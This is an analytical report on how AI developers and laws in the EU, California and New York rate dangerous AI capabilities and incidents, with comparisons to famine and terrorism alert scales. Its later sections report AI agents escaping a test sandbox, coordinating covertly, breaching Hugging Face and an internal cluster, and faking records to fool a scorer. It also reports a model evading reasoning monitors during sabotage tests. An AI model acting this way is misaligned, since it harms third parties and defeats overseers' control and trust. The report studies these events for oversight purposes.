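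This is a clear improvement, but people can get around it. According to its *NTAS Frequently Asked Questions*, the Department of Homeland Security later added "bulletins" for general trends in terrorism. These let it issue broad warnings again. An end date also doesn't guarantee that a declaration will end, as the WHO's long-running polio emergency shows.

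## How do companies and laws decide today that an AI system is dangerous?

The leading AI companies publish far more about how they rate danger than US officials did about terrorism alerts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards each ability requires. With each major model, they publish test results and their own ratings in a document called a system card or model card. Laws in the European Union, California and New York add reporting requirements but mostly leave developers to rate their models' abilities themselves.

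### What the levels mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, which only partly match them. In shortened form:

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives real help to people with a basic technical background | CB-1: much the same |
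| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the work without people | CB-2: can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| Cyberattacks | High: removes the main obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own | None |
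| AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates the research | Could replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Acting against the developer's intentions | None | People rely on the system so heavily that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results |

OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must meet the same standard during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

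Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The company sets an alert threshold below each level, a test result that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in November 2025, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. The alert threshold is much like Level 1 on the asteroid scale, which is also a signal for specialists.

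An outsider could not measure any of these thresholds the way a survey team can measure whether 30 per cent of children are malnourished. Anthropic's test of whether the pace of AI progress has doubled comes closest, but it depends on an estimate of how fast progress would otherwise have been.

### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

The first two important determinations under these frameworks were both precautionary.

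Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Unlike with earlier models, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It applied the third level, ASL-3, without having established that the model could do this. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

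Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI rated High for biological and chemical risk, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both decisions look right when the harm of a false alarm is weighed against the harm of a missed one, since unhelpful answers to some biologists do far less harm than a biological attack. But "High" could now mean either that the company had demonstrated the ability or that it had failed to rule it out. The famine scale grades those two situations separately. OpenAI and Anthropic explained the difference in their announcements, but readers could not tell from the rating alone which meaning applied.

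### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own.

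Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This is a serious argument, and a company that paused alone might well achieve little. But crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to all the safeguards it considers necessary. Its firmest promise of delay applies only if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

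The policy is also less specific about evidence. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that competitors are already creating, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

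Outside review is mandatory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so whether outsiders must check the company depends on the company's own finding. This is an odd arrangement, though it is less of a problem because the trust can request a review at any time. On the famine scale, a partner organisation can trigger a review even when the country team sees no famine.

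The rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its rules between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and version 3.4 was still in force at the start of December. The famine analysts' manual, by comparison, has stayed the same since 2021. Some change is unavoidable in such a fast-moving field, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new definitions of the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, so "not crossed" may not mean the same in that report as in the one before.

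In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that nuclear and aviation companies have to make, though OpenAI describes this as an aspiration.

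On 18 November, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The paper groups safeguards by stage: research, use by staff, and release to the public. During research, models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.

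Safeguards that depend on the stage, unlike those that depend on a rating, still work if the company has underrated the model. They also apply before any rating exists, including during the tests that produce it. Those tests can cause harm themselves. In July, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI's decision about its model Astra shows how the whole procedure works. In early August, the company announced that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. It slowed the model's development, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had reached Critical, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI released the model two days later.

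Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

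Finally, experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that took over the computer when someone opened a single file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence of an alarming ability. Whether it meets the written definition is a matter of judgement, because the definition requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention, and the announcement describes expert-led work on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI judged all the evidence together, much as famine analysts do. Its conclusion was probably correct, and it had a commercial reason to decide otherwise. But no rule sets how many systems count as "many", so a less cautious company could have rated the same results only High.

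OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, where testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers, would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop unauthorised actions.

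OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told the model to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against one of its own safeguards, but it alone decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and it was about to sell the product.

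OpenAI voluntarily informed the US government of the August finding, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Different ratings for rival models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. OpenAI rated its model Critical for cyberattacks, High for biological and chemical weapons and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher weapons threshold or its AI research threshold. It rated the risk from misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) as low.

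Most of the difference between these labels comes from their definitions, but someone who saw only the labels would conclude that OpenAI's model is much more dangerous than the other.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack ability, so Fable 5.2 could not have crossed one, but Anthropic does test for this ability and restrict it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The two companies responded similarly to a similar danger, but Anthropic, unlike the other company, did not assign it a level.

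For AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it is as useful as a good engineering assistant. Anthropic has a single threshold, which a model reaches if it could replace the whole research staff or double the pace of progress. A model could easily reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's. The companies seem to agree most on biology, where their definitions are also most alike. Both have models past the threshold for helping novices, and neither has declared that its model is past the higher one.

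In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews the system cards of major models, accepts Anthropic's decision on weapons and tentatively accepts the one on misalignment. But he thinks Anthropic should have judged that the model crossed the threshold for AI research. A few days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

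Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in what AI can do, not of researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year. Progress at double the rate would make it 81 times as effective, because two years of ninefold gains would fit into one. At 1.9 times the rate, the gain would be about 65-fold. If METR's factor measures the same thing, its central estimate is just below the threshold and its upper estimate is well above it. If it measures something closer to researchers' productivity, the rate of progress may have risen less.

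Anthropic's finding is defensible, but its standard of proof has changed. In May 2025, the company acted because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Under the current policy, the research threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that its conditions hold. An estimate that runs from 1.9 to 3 could easily lead to opposite conclusions under those two rules.

The weapons finding has a different weakness, which is that the threshold was not tied to a number in advance. Teams of experts used the model to plan difficult biological projects, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that these results fall short of the threshold and asks what higher number would have crossed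 it. Without such a number, each small rise can seem unimportant.

Safeguards do not always follow the thresholds either. According to Anthropic's online summary of its ratings (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have both crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Yet Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards, because its abilities are well above Sonnet's. This is sensible caution, but a reader who knew only the thresholds would expect the two models to have the same protection. According to the same page, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, after incidents in cybersecurity testing made the company less certain. The page gives no probability for either term, so readers cannot tell how large the change was.

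Outsiders also test the models. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological threats, describes one such check in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October. Its testers found that an early version of the model, with the external classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, and published a summary on 2 December. The check improved a safeguard, but OpenAI still set the rating. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside organisations, including METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

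### What the laws count as a trigger

Legislators have mostly chosen as triggers the amount of computing used to train a model and harm that has already happened, both of which are easier to establish than a dangerous ability.

The EU AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model should be exempt. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computing, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it must publish a list of the models in the class. This is the closest thing in these laws to an official determination about an AI model, but it has only one level, and models usually reach it because of the amount of computing used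 to train them.

Computing power is a proxy for danger that becomes less accurate as training methods improve. California's law starts at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, and better methods then cut the computing needed for the same ability to a third each year. After two years, a rival could match the model with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The new model would be as dangerous but fall far below California's threshold and only slightly above Europe's.

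The act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

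Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Once they learn that their model was involved, they have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The code does not require them to publish the reports.

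The code also requires developers to define measurable risk tiers for each of four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation). The tiers must be based mainly on what a model can do, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. This gives the company frameworks a legal form, but each developer still writes its own tiers. Two companies could comply fully and still rate similar models differently, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now.

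California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework with the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law counts only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

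Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
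- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers a warning sign before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days under the European code but would not have to report the theft under this part of California's law.

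The public learns little about individual incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without names. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and those summaries are also confidential.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's definitions closely, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own annual report.

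| Framework or law | Criterion | Who decides | Outside check | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds, described in words | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Invited testers; full review mandatory only in one case | System cards, and Risk Reports with some parts removed |
| OpenAI | High and Critical in three areas | Company leadership, on staff advice | Invited testers and assessors | System cards and announcements |
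| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts | Internal governance bodies | Invited testers | Model cards and safety reports |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Computing power or a Commission decision; serious incidents; tiers that developers define | The developer first; the Commission can classify models | The AI Office; independent evaluators in many cases | A list of systemic-risk models, but not incident reports |
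| California's SB 53 | Computing power and revenue; critical safety incidents | The developer | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but does not rate models | Frameworks, reports on new models and a yearly incident summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | The developer | A new state office | Frameworks and the office's yearly report |

The laws have also given companies a second set of definitions. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that the company's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal limits for computing power. Anthropic also handles California's definition in a separate document. A model can therefore be "Critical" under its developer's rules without triggering any duty to report an incident, as long as nothing has yet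 gone wrong. In that case the public learns of the danger from a document the developer wrote.

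## What evidence should show that an AI system has crossed a threshold?

Readers can judge a developer's rating only by the evidence behind it. That evidence comes from capability tests, trials that measure whether a model helps people do harm, real incidents and expert judgement. Each of these can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Capability tests

A capability test measures how many of a fixed set of tasks a model completes. Developers can run one before release and repeat it on each new model. But the result applies only to the tasks and conditions of the test.

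A low test score can understate an AI system's ability, because some tasks may be faulty. ExploitGym, a test of cyberattack ability, has 898 tasks. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had never answered 198 of them correctly, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to attack in the way the instructions require. Even a perfect model that followed the instructions would therefore score only 60 to 70 per cent.

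High scores can mislead too. If 30 per cent of the 898 tasks, or 269, could not be solved as instructed, and no model had solved 198 of the same 898, then OpenAI's models had correctly answered at least 71 of those 269. This was possible because OpenAI's grader checked the answer but not the method.

A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a 14 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so 20 failures cannot safely rule out that success rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

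A model's set-up, meaning the instructions and software around it, can matter as much as the model itself. OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the surrounding computer systems while attempting ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the company added the set-up it uses for ChatGPT. A rating should therefore state which set-up it covers. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

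### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only ordinary resources, such as the internet. They compare how well each group plans or carries out a safe substitute for a dangerous task. This is more direct evidence of danger than a model's test score, because a model can score well and still be little help to a beginner.

These trials are expensive, so they tend to be small, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect or suggest one that does not exist. Suppose that two of ten people succeed without the model and five of ten succeed with it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 17 per cent of the time. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 trials.

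Anthropic's November 2026 trial of Fable 5.2 had a different weakness, because its figure of 15 working days was the graders' estimate, not a measurement from a second group that worked without the model.

### Incidents

An incident shows what a system did outside a test, so nobody can dismiss it as hypothetical. But incidents become known only if someone notices and discloses them, and an unreleased model has had little chance to cause any.

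Counts of incidents are hard to interpret. California's attorney-general described the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, as one of "80 known incidents", according to a summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That count could mean that AI agents are behaving worse, that companies are running more of them, or that more people are looking for incidents. Calculating an incident rate would require knowing how many agents are in use.

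The records can also be wrong. METR found that all or nearly all of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. But an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), describes models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as attacking outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". A reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models took part in that attack.

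### Expert judgement

Experts can weigh different kinds of evidence and consider dangers that nobody has measured. Every rating needs some expert judgment, if only to decide whether a test was good. But experts often read the same few studies, and some work for the companies whose models they assess. Few have a long record of predictions about AI risk that others can check.

METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The company's threshold is a doubling, so the estimate couldn't settle whether it had been crossed. Giving the numbers was still useful, because "AI is greatly speeding up research" would have hidden how close the case was.

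### Three standards of proof

Ratings also depend on how much proof the developer requires. Three standards are in use:

- *Demonstrated*: direct evidence shows that the system has crossed the threshold.
- *Supported by reasonable evidence*: several sources indicate that it has, but part of the case is inference, as in the lower grade of famine finding.
- *Not ruled out*: the evidence cannot exclude that it has.

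People easily confuse being unable to rule out a danger level with confirming that a system has reached it. On 25 August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had "hit a critical safety threshold", when OpenAI had announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level. A day later, OpenAI still wrote only that models of this class "may have cyber-critical capabilities". Fortune's wording turned out to be right, but OpenAI did not confirm that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September, a week after the article.

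The standard of evidence affects how much testing a developer does. If a threshold counts as crossed only when someone has demonstrated it, a developer that tests little will rarely find anything and will get a reassuring rating. If it counts as crossed until someone rules it out, the same developer will keep a high rating. The second standard therefore works better when the developer controls the evidence.

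A serious drawback of this standard is that a strict version would keep every model at the top level permanently, because nobody can prove that a model will never help anyone build a weapon. The US terrorism alert got stuck in a similar way, at yellow. The decision-maker needs some positive reason for concern first, such as a score near the level at which earlier models became dangerous.

Requiring proof also involves a judgement about which error is worse. By the formula for when to raise an alarm, waiting for 95 per cent certainty makes sense only if a false alarm does 19 times as much harm as a missed one. That assumption is very hard to defend for weapons that could kill thousands of people. It is probably best to let the required standard of proof vary with the possible harm and to print the standard next to every rating.

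### Applying the famine scale's method

Famine analysts rarely have the measurements they want, so they agree in advance on substitutes and on how much each one counts. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest something similar for AI, with measurable proxies defined before incidents occur. For a threshold on cyberattacks, a set might look like this:

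| Question | Direct evidence | Proxy indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model carry out an attack? | Outside testers watch it attack realistic, well-defended test systems | Its score on tasks that nobody has published |
| Does it help people attack? | A trial with a comparison group | Graders' estimate of the time it saves |
| Does it stay within its limits? | Full records of what it did in use | How often monitors flag forbidden actions |

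An AI system should not have to cross every threshold, as an area must cross all three on the famine scale, because a model that can carry out attacks alone is dangerous even if it is a poor assistant. A better rule would require analysts to support whichever claim they make with at least one piece of direct evidence and two proxies, and to explain any conflicting evidence.

The sources would have to be independent. Three tests built from the same public list of software flaws should count as one, since a model that had seen the list in training would do well on all three. Each proxy would also need a conversion to the outcome it stands for. Analysts had nine surveys from which to estimate that conversion for the arm measurements in Gaza, but for most AI tests, nobody has a comparable set of cases that links scores to real attacks.

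A model should have a separate label when there is too little evidence to classify it. Three developers could have equally dangerous models but allow different amounts of outside testing. The first gives outsiders full access, and they find good evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. The second lets them test only a version with strict filters, which refuses every request. The third gives them no access. If a public list named only the models known to be dangerous, the most open developer would look the worst. The list should also show the other two models as "not classified", with the reason beside the label.

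The reason a system is "not classified" matters because it shows whether the developer refused access or scientists lack an adequate test. Some developers might still prefer to be listed as refusing access than to receive a bad rating, just as an army might prefer an area to be left unclassified on the famine map. Analysts could partly counter this by showing the rating of the most similar model that outsiders have examined.

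Investigators would also need enough access to determine whether a system had crossed the threshold. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation of misbehaving agents should establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

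### Eight criteria and ten incidents

A set of criteria can look sensible and still miss the cases it exists to catch. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents. The criteria run in sequence:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military use?
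3. Does it need immediate escalation, before anyone confirms harm? This covers help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control.
4. Does it share a cause with other incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has it caused, and does the severity reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to coordinate to contain it?
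7. Has it caused irreversible damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault other systems may share?

The third criterion copies the WHO's short list of diseases that countries must always report. The results were:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
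| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military target selection; a company's alleged failure to report a violent user |

Some of these results are less reliable than they appear from the totals. Gomez and colleagues escalated the deepfake and psychological cases on severity, which requires level 4, but neither case scored above level 3 in any category when they used the scale's written descriptions. Their judgement that the combined harm was severe is reasonable, but someone who applied the written scale strictly would have missed both cases. They discarded the ricin plot partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and "not classified" would be a better answer there too. The results also cannot show how often the criteria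 would fail, because they cover only ten hand-picked incidents, judged by the people who wrote the criteria.

The more valuable result is their list of four design faults in current rules, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

If a declaration has to wait for confirmed harm, it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone connects the harm to an AI system. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or discover that thieves have copied the weights, but any deaths will happen somewhere the developer cannot see.

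Another fault is judging every incident separately. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while all of them together rate 4 or 5. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance already require firms to add together incidents with the same cause.

Some thresholds are impossible to test in practice. The EU AI Act treats a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, but an engineer checking logs has no list of what counts as a breach.

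Finally, the rules are written for harm that happens as a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. This harm has no start date and no single cause to report, so a trigger based on its presence would either stay on permanently or never go off.

One proposal is to watch for changes from the normal rate. If that rate were seven users in every 10,000, for instance, a developer might have to report a rise to ten. Banks monitor fraud this way, and it seems the most practical approach. But it means accepting the starting rate as normal, and at present only the developers have the data to set it.

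### Checking the California statute

Gomez and colleagues are right about SB 53's main weakness but wrong about some details. They cite section 1107 for their claim that theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), that section belongs to the Labor Code and defines terms for whistleblower protections. The duty to report incidents uses a separate definition, in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, which covers only "death or bodily injury". The weakness is therefore worse than they suggest, because thieves could use stolen weights to do enormous financial damage without triggering this part of the reporting duty.

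The paper is also right that deception by a model is the only trigger that needs no confirmed harm. But it leaves out the statute's two conditions. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. The second condition requires the kind of judgement about evidence that developers find hardest.

Gomez and colleagues present the figures of 50 people and $1 billion as the law's thresholds for incidents, but those figures define "catastrophic risk". A single injury is enough for an incident if a developer has lost control of a model. Their example of a gap in the law, a cyberattack that causes psychological harm to 10,000 users, probably still holds, because psychological harm is unlikely to count as bodily injury.

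### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test its models' cyberattack abilities with many of their usual safeguards switched off. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. The main events, mostly from the timeline that OpenAI published, were:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service |
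| 26 May | An agent gained unintended internet access; an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May |
| 4–8 July | The service failed under heavy use by agents; OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted testing, and agents soon set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and broke into its servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access |
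| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an AI agent |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; an OpenAI alert led to an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published separate reports |
| 21 September | The UN AI Panel published a brief on the incident |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI |

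Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Its announcement described more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

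The explanation of the motive changed as the evidence improved, so a determination issued in July would have identified the culprit correctly but given the wrong motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents could already work out the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check their records and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

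METR also found that agents had faked records in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. The trials were small, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel found that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal their actions. It did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

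Public bodies classified the same breach in different ways. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), another AI-generated entry, lists it as an incident on the grounds that it disrupted critical infrastructure, though Hugging Face arguably doesn't fit that description. On 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reports.

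That was probably right for the three triggers that require harm. The fourth is less clear, because agents did fake records. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and a critic could reply that ExploitGym tests cyberattacks and was not designed to provoke deception. The official also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings on the faked records. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory disclosure under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web.

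### Grading the evidence

The evidence about the breach is much stronger for some claims than for others:

| Claim | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The incident occurred | Demonstrated | The full extent of the damage is less certain |
| The agents pursued unintended goals | Supported by reasonable evidence | Nearly all the detailed records came from OpenAI |
| Humans may lose control | Not ruled out | One breach is little evidence about more capable agents |

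The first claim is as well supported as any in this field. Hugging Face used its own records to identify the breach and announced it five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. The two companies had separate data and different interests, and OpenAI's admission harmed its own reputation.

The agents' actions are well established for the second claim. Their instructions were to use one specified weakness in one program, but hundreds of them attacked another company instead. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board quickly joined the attack, and many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

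The agents' goals are harder to establish than their actions. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that it noted any removal important to its conclusions. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and could not rule out that it misled them. Another possible explanation is that the agents treated messages from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in some settings, but METR did not have the scope to investigate this. The UN AI Panel relied on the same records, so its brief adds expert judgement but is not a further independent source.

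If the third claim means that a company can lose control of some agents for days or weeks, the breach has already shown it. If it means a lasting loss of control with severe consequences, the evidence is limited. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Some findings are reassuring. A few agents refused to join the attack, and OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company made that calculation after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and more capable agents may be better at evading monitoring.

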